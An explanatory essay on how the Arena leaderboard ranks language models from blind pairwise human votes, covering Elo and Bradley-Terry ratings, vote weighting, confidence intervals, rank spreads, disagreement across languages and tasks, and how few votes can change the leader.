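# Ranking language models by blind human comparison, and how well the rankings reflect use at work

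## What blind pairwise voting is and what is claimed for it

Blind pairwise voting is a method for ranking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person writes a prompt, reads an answer from each of two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Each vote is a pairwise comparison, which records which answer is better without scoring either. A statistical procedure uses many thousands of these votes to calculate a rating for each model, and a leaderboard lists the models from highest to lowest rating.

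The largest public leaderboard of this kind belongs to Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. The Next Web (2026) reported that developers consult it before releasing models and making product decisions. Many of the people who act on such a ranking want to know which model will do best at their own work, but no voter was asked that question. Whether the ranking can help them depends first on how the voting works.

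### One battle

Arena calls each blind comparison a battle, and each one begins with an empty text box. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of the method, that they provided no preset prompts because they wanted visitors to ask a wide range of their own questions. Free access to good models gives people a reason to visit.

When someone asks for, say, a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, the site sends the request to two models and shows the two letters side by side without naming the models. The system that Chiang and colleagues describe pairs models of similar strength more often than others, because their order is hardest to determine.

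The voter can now vote or continue the conversation. A follow-up ("make it firmer") goes to the same two models, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* confirms for the current site, and the voter can keep sending messages until they prefer one model. In the data up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single exchange.

To end the battle, the voter picks letter A or letter B as the winner, declares a tie or clicks "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a relative verdict, so the winning letter may still be poor. Voters who choose "both are bad" are making an absolute judgment, against their own standard. LMArena described this option to new users as the choice for two responses that "aren't up to your standards".

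The site shows which models wrote the letters only after the vote. The conversation may then continue with a newly drawn pair of models. Only blind votes count toward the ranking. In *Chatbot Arena*, the blog post that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) left out every vote from a conversation in which the names were already showing. A voter could still identify a model by asking who made it, so Chiang and colleagues use a keyword filter to remove conversations containing names such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic. Arena also shares some of the feedback with developers to help them improve their models, according to its *How It Works*.

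### Why compare, why live, why blind

Chiang and colleagues give a practical reason for asking voters to compare answers instead of marking them. Tens of thousands of strangers share no grading rubric. One person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give nine, so a model's average mark would depend partly on how harsh its markers happened to be. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers, so the voter's harshness applies to both and doesn't affect which one wins. However, a vote records only which answer won, not by how much, so a brilliant answer that beats a good one earns the same single win as a mediocre answer that beats a dreadful one.

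Zheng and colleagues also listed what a ranking system based on comparisons should do. It should work when there are too many models to compare every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order in which any two models are either ranked or tied. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 for 50 models to 79,800 for 400. Arena avoids having to compare every pair by using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one language model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings, so results from some pairs provide information about the rest.

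Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and a program checks the model's answers against a key. Such tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. Chiang and colleagues object that they leave out the open-ended requests people make of a chatbot, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write a definitive answer. They also worry about contamination. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the text that models train on, and a high score may then reflect memory. Voting on visitors' own prompts addresses these problems, because fresh prompts are hard to leak in advance and a vote needs no answer key. But such a test is not repeatable, since each model answers different questions from different people.

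The models' names are hidden because a voter who knew that an answer came from a famous laboratory might vote for it based on the laboratory's reputation. LMArena says one purpose of its design, which combines hidden names with changing prompts and voters, is to reduce bias.

### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, an academic research group, and the SkyLab at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first data date from 24 April 2023, and its first leaderboard, published on 3 May, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B on top. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and LMSYS (2024) later put the count above 800,000, for more than 90 models. Arena's blog records 3 million votes in April 2025, the project's conversion into a company that spring, and its change of name to Arena in January 2026. In *$100M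 in eight months*, a letter to users from June 2026, chief executive Angelopoulos counted over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, which means most conversations end without a vote. The votes also cover more than chat text. Between May 2025 and January 2026, LMArena gathered 50 million of them across text, vision, video, images, search and web development. The company has since widened its aims. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo, 2026) reports that Arena says it has moved on from human preference to measuring factuality and the performance of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

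### Preference, capability and usefulness

A battle records a preference, meaning which of two answers one person liked more at that moment. Capability is what a model can do when someone checks the result against a correct one, whether or not anybody likes the answer. Usefulness is how much the answer helps the person get the job done. The three are easy to confuse because an answer can easily have all of them, but it can also have some without the others.

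Suppose a payroll clerk asks for a spreadsheet formula for overtime, paid at one and a half times the hourly rate for every hour above forty. Answer A is friendly and well laid out. Its formula subtracts 40 from the hours worked and multiplies the result by 1.5 times the rate, and a worked example shows that 45 hours at $20 an hour earns $150 in overtime. Answer B is only a formula, which does the same calculation but returns zero for anyone who worked forty hours or fewer. The clerk reads both, sees that the example is correct and votes for A. An examiner with an answer key would choose B, because A's formula would deduct $240 from the pay of a colleague who worked 32 hours at the same rate. But B uses a function that the clerk's old spreadsheet program lacks, so it produces an error message when pasted in, and neither answer lets the clerk finish the payroll.

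Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check a sample of the comparisons. On the whole, the students agreed with each other more often than with the voters. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Descriptions of the leaderboard switch between these ideas. The Next Web says it measures what people prefer, not whether an answer is factually correct. Chiang and colleagues write that their study assesses helpfulness. Angelopoulos thanks voters for making it possible to evaluate "real-world AI capabilities", which is a much stronger claim than saying the leaderboard records what visitors liked.

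### Construct, criterion and ecological validity

Psychologists have long dealt with this sort of gap. They can't inspect a personality directly to check a personality test, so they ask about the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 benchmarks for language models. It breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. On Arena, the task is to answer whatever a visitor types and the metric is the vote, but the phenomenon is unsettled. A vote measures what visitors like almost by definition, but treating it as a measure of capability requires evidence that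 the two are connected.

One way to show that a test is valid is to show that its results agree with an independent measure of the outcome that matters, which is called criterion validity. An entrance exam has criterion validity if the students who do well in it go on to do well in the course. For a chat leaderboard, the independent measure might be scores on problems with known answers, or the time a model saves people in their jobs. A leaderboard could agree with one of these and not the other.

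A study has ecological validity if what researchers find in the test setting holds in the settings where people use the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it more narrowly to mean how reliably the information that reaches the senses indicates the object in the world. According to the entry, researchers now use the term to satisfy a formality in their own work or to attack other people's, and it is more helpful to ask on which dimension a study resembles the world. The psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed three such dimensions in 2001: the setting, the stimuli and the responses.

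In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) adapt Schmuckler's scheme to language models, using the categories of content (what people put into the model), task (what the model has to do with it) and context (the technical and human setting of the exchange). For a lawyer's assistant, the content might be a ninety-page lease, the task to find two clauses that conflict, and the context a firm's document system with a partner who will check the result. Wang and colleagues credit Chatbot Arena with progress on content, because its prompts come from real users, and GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with progress on task.

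Context has had the least attention, and their own experiment suggests that it deserves more. They sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the public chat websites and the programming interfaces that testers generally use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interfaces. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between two successive versions of the model.

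Fixed benchmarks also raise questions about validity. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Doubts about Arena's validity are therefore not a reason to go back to a fixed test.

### The argument in five premises

A model's top rank on the leaderboard justifies buying it for a company's staff if five things are true.

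1. Pooled votes give a stable ranking. People with different tastes, asking about different things in different months, have to add up to one order, and another batch of voters would have to produce much the same one.
2. Votes reward better answers. A model has to win mostly because its answers are more correct, more complete or better suited to the request, and only rarely because they are longer or more flattering.
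3. Neither developers nor organised voters shift the result. A high place is worth money to a laboratory and the site is open to everyone, so the ranking has to withstand people who want a particular model to win.
4. The ranking follows capability. Models near the top also have to do better when someone checks their work against correct results. This is a claim of criterion validity.
5. What holds for chat comparisons holds for work. The model that wins on visitors' prompts has to be the one that serves people best in their jobs, with their material and in their surroundings. This is a claim of ecological validity.

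Arena's founders have defended much of this. Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between voters and experts, and describe a statistical check for voters who behave abnormally. The founders have been less consistent about whether votes on chats reflect use at work. At the launch, Zheng and colleagues wrote only that the votes represent "some use cases". LMSYS later described its mission as rating models "under real-world use cases". In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues write that the prompts accurately reflect real applications, but in the discussion of limitations they concede that data from a chat website may not reflect use in production or in specialised fields.

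The premises can fail separately. A ranking may be stable and still reward charm. It may also follow capability even though many votes reward style, if the laboratories that build the strongest models also happen to give them the most agreeable manner. That link would weaken as soon as a developer trained for manner alone. A leaderboard that is otherwise sound can still mislead a buyer whose staff do work that nobody brings to a chat site. Each premise may also hold only partly, or only for some models and tasks. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with how a ranking is calculated from votes.

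## How votes become ratings

The share of battles a model wins depends on its opponents as well as on the model, so ranking models by that share can mislead. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats a weaker model C in 70 of 100. A has won 60% of its battles and B has won 55%. If the site had instead paired B with C 900 times, and B had still won 70% of those battles, B's share would be 67%. B would then rank above A, even though its answers were no better than before.

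Models on Arena face very different opponents. Pairing models of similar strength pulls every model's share of wins towards half, and a model from 2023 got most of its wins and losses against other models from 2023. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, with 9.2 million votes. An even spread would give each possible pair about 100 votes, but many pairs have none, because the site retired one model before it added the other. A rating therefore has to account for each opponent's strength and make models comparable even if they were never paired.

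### Elo ratings

Arena's first leaderboard used the Elo system, which chess organisations have used for more than sixty years. Every player has a rating, and each game moves it according to how surprising the result was:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (S − E)

S is A's result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. E is A's expected result, calculated from the two ratings before the game, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, a player who beats an equal opponent gains 16 points and the opponent loses 16. Beating someone rated 400 points lower gains only 3 points, because E was 0.91.

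This method gives recent games the most weight. That suits chess, where players improve and decline, but it makes the ratings of language models that stay the same depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 points and each wins one of two battles. If A wins first and B second, B finishes about three points ahead. If the order is reversed, A finishes ahead. A smaller K reduces the effect, but a strong new model then takes longer to reach its proper rating.

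LMSYS's early ratings varied considerably, and it could not remove the variation by adjusting K alone. So it began shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the resulting Elo scores. The ratings became steadier, but the margins of error it calculated from those shuffles were too wide.

In December 2023, LMSYS stopped updating ratings after each vote. Chess organisers around the world need a method they can apply after each game, but Arena has its whole voting history in one place and can calculate all the ratings together. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score calculated from all the votes at once settles on a final value, unlike one updated vote by vote.

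The new method assumes that each model stays the same, so LMSYS had to decide what counted as one model. It had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. Once it separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. Users might have preferred the older version, or the voters might have changed, since the two versions had been on the site in different months. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back on the site. In about 1,000 new votes, it still performed well.

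### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It uses the same link between ratings and results as Elo, but gives each competitor one fixed, unknown rating R. The chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The number 400 is a convention from chess, and it means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

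| Lead in rating points | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A small lead in rating barely changes the odds of winning a single battle. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard by 7 points, which gives it a 51% chance of beating the second-place model. Its lead over the fifteenth-place model was 34 points, which gives it a 55% chance. A person who used the first and fifteenth models for a day might well prefer the fifteenth.

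Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. The votes therefore can't determine the overall level of the scale, and Chiang and colleagues set one model's rating at zero and measure the others from there. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 in the example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, but about 1445 on Arena's leaderboard in November 2026. The two lists also differ in their votes and adjustments, but the 321-point difference is not evidence that the model improved.

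To find the ratings, a program looks for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For any proposed ratings, the formula gives a probability for the outcome of each vote. Multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. The program works with logarithms, which turn the long product into a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over all votes of log P(winner beats loser)

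A won 60 of its 100 battles with B and lost 40. The log-likelihood of that result is −69.3 if their ratings are equal, −67.3 if A leads by 70 points and −69.7 if A leads by 150. The 70-point lead fits best because it corresponds to a 60% win rate for A. The result is about 7.5 times as probable with that lead as with equal ratings.

The same calculation can compare models that were never paired directly. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a lead of 70.4 points. B's odds against C are 70 to 30, or 2.33, which corresponds to a lead of 147.2 points. Adding the two leads puts A 217.6 points above C. That lead corresponds to odds of 3.5 to 1, the product of the two odds, so A's predicted win rate against C is 77.8%.

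That prediction might be wrong. Suppose visitors then compare A with C 100 times and A wins only 65. No set of three ratings can produce 60%, 70% and 65% together, so the program finds the closest fit, which puts A 36 points above B, and B 109 points above C. These ratings predict that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time. Each prediction is off by about 5 percentage points, but each model's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. The method always produces a single order, whether or not people's preferences form one.

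### Ties and "both are bad"

The formula allows only a win or a loss, but voters can also choose a tie or "both are bad". LMSYS extended the method by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, and the ranking code counts "both are bad" the same way. Strictly speaking, the percentages above are therefore a model's wins plus half its ties.

Counting ties this way draws the ratings closer together. If A wins 45 of 100 battles against B, loses 25 and ties 30, it scores 60 out of 100 and leads by 70 points. Without the ties, A has won 45 of 70 battles and leads by 102 points. Arena also publishes a leaderboard that excludes ties. In November 2026, first and 200th place were about 205 points apart on that leaderboard, compared with 152 on the standard one. The top eight models were in the same order on both.

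The choice matters more for what a buyer can learn from the ratings. Two excellent letters to a landlord can earn half a point each, and so can two useless ones, so the ratings don't record whether the voter thought the answers were good. If every model on the site became equally worse overnight, voters might click "both are bad" far more often, but the ratings would not show the decline. A tie may also depend more on the prompt than on the models, since any competent model can name the capital of France.

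### Weighting votes from unequal samples

When votes conflict, pairs with more votes have more influence on the ratings. In the example above, A led B by 36 points after 100 battles between each pair. If visitors had compared A with C 900 times instead of 100, and A had still won 65%, A's lead over B would have shrunk to 21 points, even with the same record against B.

Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote by the probability that the site would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of selection counts twice as much as one on a pair with a 2% chance. They aim to estimate the ratings that would result if the site chose every pair equally often. In the example, this weighting would restore A's lead to 36 points.

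There is independent evidence that uneven numbers of comparisons cause problems. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry and two other rating methods on human votes. The researchers calculated rankings from part of the data and checked them against win rates in the rest. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. When they were not, Glicko, a system used in e-sports, tended to be the most consistent method.

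That comparison came before Arena introduced its current weights in July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes them as inversely proportional to how often battles appear. It also reports that margins of error grew and more models tied, because chance has more influence on the result when a few votes on a rare pair count heavily.

Arena writes in its policy on testing models, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), that this weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena sets. That claim is too strong for pairs of models that were never on the site at the same time. Those pairs have no votes to weight, so their relative ratings depend on chains of other comparisons and on the Bradley-Terry formula being right.

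### Choosing which models meet

The site also needs fewer votes if it chooses its pairs carefully. One more vote adds little information about a pair that already has thousands of votes or in which one model nearly always wins. Chiang and colleagues designed an adaptive rule that estimates how much one more vote would narrow each pair's margin of error, then chooses pairs with probability proportional to that reduction. If two pairs have equally variable votes, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400.

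They compared the adaptive rule with random pairing in a simulation, using artificial votes generated from ratings fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a precision of 0.2, the adaptive rule needed 4,400 votes and random pairing needed 6,800. To estimate the ratings to a precision of 0.3, which is about 52 points on the leaderboard's scale, the adaptive rule needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200.

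The smaller saving, about 5%, is the one that matters for the leaderboard, because the leaderboard shows ratings. It is probably smaller because the rule aims to improve the estimate for each pair separately, while a rating already combines evidence from every pair. If models A and C have both often been compared with B, a shortage of votes between A and C does less harm to their ratings.

Arena's current policy is simpler. It describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with extra battles for new and leading models. Visitors are most interested in these models' positions, and the new ones also have the fewest votes.

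### Margins of error

A rating comes with a confidence interval, such as 1522 ± 5. If fresh votes of the same kind were collected 100 times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95 of the intervals would contain the value being estimated. The interval accounts for chance variation in which votes were collected, but not for changes in who votes or what they ask.

The bootstrap is one way to calculate an interval. A program draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every rating. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much each rating depends on chance.

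Chiang and colleagues preferred a faster method known as the sandwich estimate. The usual shortcut looks at how sharply the likelihood falls as a rating moves away from its best value. A steep fall means the votes pin the rating down well. However, this shortcut assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes voters correctly. The sandwich estimate also measures how far the actual votes scatter around the formula's predictions:

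V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H is the steepness of the likelihood, G is the scatter of the votes, and V is the resulting uncertainty in the ratings. The name comes from G sitting between the two copies of H⁻¹. With enough votes, the intervals remain valid even if the formula is only an approximation, but they then describe uncertainty about the ratings that fit best overall, which may still predict particular pairs badly.

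Chiang and colleagues tested the intervals by inventing ratings, generating votes from them and counting how often the intervals contained the invented ratings. The intervals did so about as often as they should, however many models were compared. The artificial votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so this tested the calculation but not whether the formula fits real voters.

The records differ on when the site adopted sandwich intervals. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had chosen them, but according to Arena's changelog, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025. Arena then switched to a direct formula based on the same general theory as the sandwich estimate, and found that the new intervals were nearly identical to the bootstrap ones.

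Halving an interval takes about four times as many votes. In mid-November 2026, the top model in Arena's table had 4,273 votes and an interval of ± 10 points, while the second had 20,779 votes and an interval of ± 5. Arena's policy is to list a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty. One model in the table had 819 votes and an interval of ± 21.

### From ratings to ranks

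For a long time, the leaderboard ranked a model by counting how many others were clearly above it:

rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

A model ranked first if no other model was clearly better, so several models could share first place. Chiang and colleagues chose this rule because it is unlikely to rank any model too low. It does not similarly guard against ranking a model too high, and it favours models with few votes, because these models have wider intervals and so fewer competitors are clearly above them.

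In the November 2026 table, for example, a model from Moonshot and one from OpenAI both had a rating of 1485. Moonshot's had about 4,000 votes and an interval of ±10, while OpenAI's had about 44,000 votes and an interval of ±4. The old rule would have ranked Moonshot's model 9th and OpenAI's 13th, only because the rating of Moonshot's model was less certain.

LMArena replaced the rule on 14 November 2025. The main column now orders models by rating, and a "rank spread" beside it gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. LMArena calculates the best position by assuming that a model's true rating is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom, and the worst position by assuming the reverse. Moonshot's model had a spread of 9 to 50 and OpenAI's had a spread of 13 to 34, so readers can now see that the position of Moonshot's model is less certain.

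The top three models all had spreads that included first place. Further down, a spread often covers twenty places or more, even for models with tens of thousands of votes, because many ratings lie within a few points of each other. Another batch of votes from the same crowd would probably reproduce the broad order but could easily reorder neighbouring models. This only partly supports the first premise, that pooled votes produce a stable ranking.

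LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but such models can still differ in rating. In the November table, the first model (spread 1 to 3) tied with the fourth (spread 3 to 10) by this definition, although the first model's entire rating interval lay above the fourth's. Two models can also differ when their rating intervals overlap. If two ratings each have an interval of ± 5 points and their errors are independent, the interval for the difference between them is about ± 7, so a gap of 8 points would count as a real difference.

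Separate 95% intervals can also be too narrow for ranking many models, because about 20 out of 400 can be expected to miss the true value. Chiang and colleagues therefore ranked models using wider intervals, designed to be right for all the models at once. LMArena does not mention such a correction in its explanation of the rank spread.

### The method in 2026

LMArena has published the code that turns votes into ratings. The package, Arena-Rank, replaced older code that LMArena no longer maintained, and LMArena says all its leaderboards use it. Arena-Rank fits the Bradley-Terry model, weights the battles and calculates the intervals directly, more than 30 times as fast as before. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it keeps Bradley-Terry because the model is efficient, has a long record in paired comparisons and makes it easy to add other factors.

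The formula includes those other factors alongside the difference in ratings. The program estimates how much a factor such as an answer's position on the screen affects the vote, and separates that effect from the strength of the models. If the answer on the left won 52% of battles between equal models, the program would attribute about 14 points to being on the left. The adjustment for length and formatting, known as style control, works the same way.

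Arena added two such factors in May 2026, when it began counting votes from direct chat, where a visitor talks to a single model of their choice. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to the changelog, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The formula now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

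The new battles also changed the mix of votes. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding, and Arena uses only the votes from them that choose A or B. Because ties pull ratings together, adding votes without ties could spread the ratings out slightly even if the models and the voters' tastes stayed the same. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the earlier votes.

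Arena also filters votes before it calculates ratings. In July 2025, it began limiting how many votes it kept for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. It also strengthened its filter for conversations in which someone tries to discover a model's identity, which make up less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, it has excluded people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. It keeps votes involving retired models because they still provide information about the models that remain.

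Outsiders can use Arena-Rank to check the arithmetic and calculate ratings from the votes that Arena has released. Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public code and data, but it releases only a fraction of its votes, and Arena-Rank keeps the rating calculation separate from data preparation. Outsiders therefore can't fully reproduce the live ranking or find out how much its order depends on the votes that Arena filtered out.

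## Whether one ranking holds across people, tasks and time

In the example of the three models, A won 60 of its 100 battles with B, and B won 70 of its 100 with C. Suppose visitors then compare A with C 100 times and each model wins 50. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, because the first two imply that A should be rated about 218 points above C, and the third implies that they should be rated equally.

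The Bradley-Terry model still returns an order. Uneven sampling only narrowed A's lead in the earlier example, but here it can put B first. The table below keeps the win rates at 60%, 70% and 50% and changes only the number of battles.

| Battles | Fitted ratings |
|---|---|
| 100 for each pair | A and B level, both 70 points above C |
| 900 between A and B, 100 for each other pair | A 59 points above B |
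| 900 between A and C, 100 for each other pair | B 29 points above A |

In the last case, B ranks first even though A won 60% of the battles between them. A and C split their many battles evenly, which pulls their ratings together, and B beats C comfortably.

Arena's weighting removes this effect and gives the tie in the first row. The order still depends on which models are on the site. If a company adds an exact copy of C, B moves 36 points ahead of A, because B usually beats the copy and A beats it only half the time.

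### Inconsistent voters and disagreeing groups

Results like these can come from people whose own preferences run in a circle. A tenant might prefer A's letter to B's because it is more accurate, B's to C's because it is shorter, and C's to A's because it is more polite. The same results can also come from people who are each perfectly consistent but disagree with one another. These 100 voters would produce exactly the win rates above:

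- 30 prefer A to B and B to C.
- 30 prefer C to A and A to B.
- 20 prefer B to A and A to C.
- 20 prefer B to C and C to A.

Different prompts can have the same effect as different people, for instance if A writes the best code and C writes the best letters.

Separate rankings for each group would resolve disagreement between groups, but no ranking can represent the preferences of one person who prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers can rarely tell from Arena's votes which problem they are seeing, because a voter usually sees only two answers to a prompt and the votes that LMArena released from 2025 don't identify the voter. They have therefore looked for disagreement between groups of votes.

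In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt. They calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would favour opposite models. The groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time on the five pairs of models that divided them most, typically because people writing in English preferred one model and people writing in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred the other. For example, people writing in other languages clearly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus was the stronger model overall.

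Votes also differ by task. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 into 53 kinds of prompt and ranked the models within each kind. They compared these rankings with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and servers, but only 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. MiniMax M1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

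Some of this reordering is due to chance, because each kind of prompt gets only a small share of the votes. But MiniMax M1's record in mathematics is too lopsided for chance to explain.

### Alternatives to a single ranking

One response is to publish several rankings. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted 389 rankings to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes and 19,000 ties. One ranking used all the votes, and each of the others used a group of at least 50 votes that shared a language, a language family, a task or a combination of these. They counted a vote as covered if a ranking gave the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. At one such threshold, five of the rankings together covered 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

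That comparison exaggerates the benefit. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, so rankings that contradict each other cover more votes. At a threshold of 50%, a ranking and its reverse would cover every vote, even if all the voters had chosen at random. Moondra and colleagues also tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. With 52 models and as few as 50 votes, a ranking can closely match the votes it was fitted to by chance.

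They also report that most decisive votes cancel out because another voter chose the opposite model from the same pair. This happens even without groups that disagree. When one model wins 60 of 100 battles against another, 80 of the votes cancel, though every voter may have the same slight preference. They also give the top-ranked model a 53% chance of beating the 50th, but the 50-point gap between the two implies 57%. Ratings spread more widely within languages than within random groups of votes, however, so language probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

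Khalaf and colleagues start from the maximal lottery, a method that gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn at random according to them wins at least half its battles on average against any opponent. In the example at the start of this section, the lottery excludes B. Against A, a draw of A or C wins half the time and a draw of B wins only 40%, so any chance of drawing B would bring the average below half. Against B, A wins 60% and C wins 30%, so A needs at least two-thirds of the probability and C can have the rest.

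Adding an exact copy of C would only split C's probability between the two, but in the Bradley-Terry ratings it moves B from level with A to clearly ahead.

A maximal lottery can still serve some voters badly. When Khalaf and colleagues applied one to all the Arena votes together, it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse in some languages. They designed a robust lottery, which makes the result for the worst-served group as good as possible. It spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. In tests on votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. A company can't easily buy a lottery over models, but it could use the models in one as a shortlist for staff who work in several languages.

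A company could go further and match answers to each person. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 115,396 English-language battles to estimate how much voters value accuracy, length, tables and other features, and how much their tastes differ. They then predicted how often a better-matched answer would beat one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user.

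When the system chose from ten finished answers, its choice won 54% of the time if it considered only the prompt, and 65% if it also considered the user's tastes. But a company normally has to choose a model before it sees the answers. When each person was given a single model for everything, the win rate was 55%, even though more than half of the people got a model other than the one preferred on average. When the system had to learn a person's tastes from 40 earlier choices, the win rate was 53%.

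Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user liked worked about as well as choosing from ten answers, winning 68% of the time against 65% on a smaller set of 100 prompts. All these figures are predictions, and the same estimates of users' tastes were used both to choose the answers and to judge which ones won, so a live test might show smaller gains. The figures still suggest that one overall favourite can be wrong for many people without making much difference to each of them.

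### How few votes decide first place

Arena's confidence intervals show how much the ratings might vary with a different random sample of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a very small set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every possible set, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

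In a release of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Both votes were losses by the second-place version, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on a rating. If the formula gives a strong model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

This fragility means that the top two models were nearly level, not that the whole ranking was arbitrary. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Under Arena's old rule, which allowed shared ranks, it took the removal of 29 votes to change which models were first. Basketball rankings can be fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in the NBA.

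Huang and colleagues found that the leader was much harder to displace in MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions. Displacing it required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that the expert judges and careful questions explain the difference, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which makes a clear leader more likely. Careless votes probably add some noise on Arena. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

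In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested more kinds of change on the same number of Arena votes. Their method changed the leader by removing five votes, adding nine or reversing three. It found a larger set of votes to remove than Huang and colleagues did, but neither method guarantees finding the smallest such set. The overall ranking was much harder to change. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and random changes had almost no effect.

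Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model, which removed 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the other 63 models changed rank, one by ten places. Arena keeps the votes of retired models, so retiring a model doesn't cause this kind of change. But the experiment confirms that a model's rank depends partly on which other models the site has tested.

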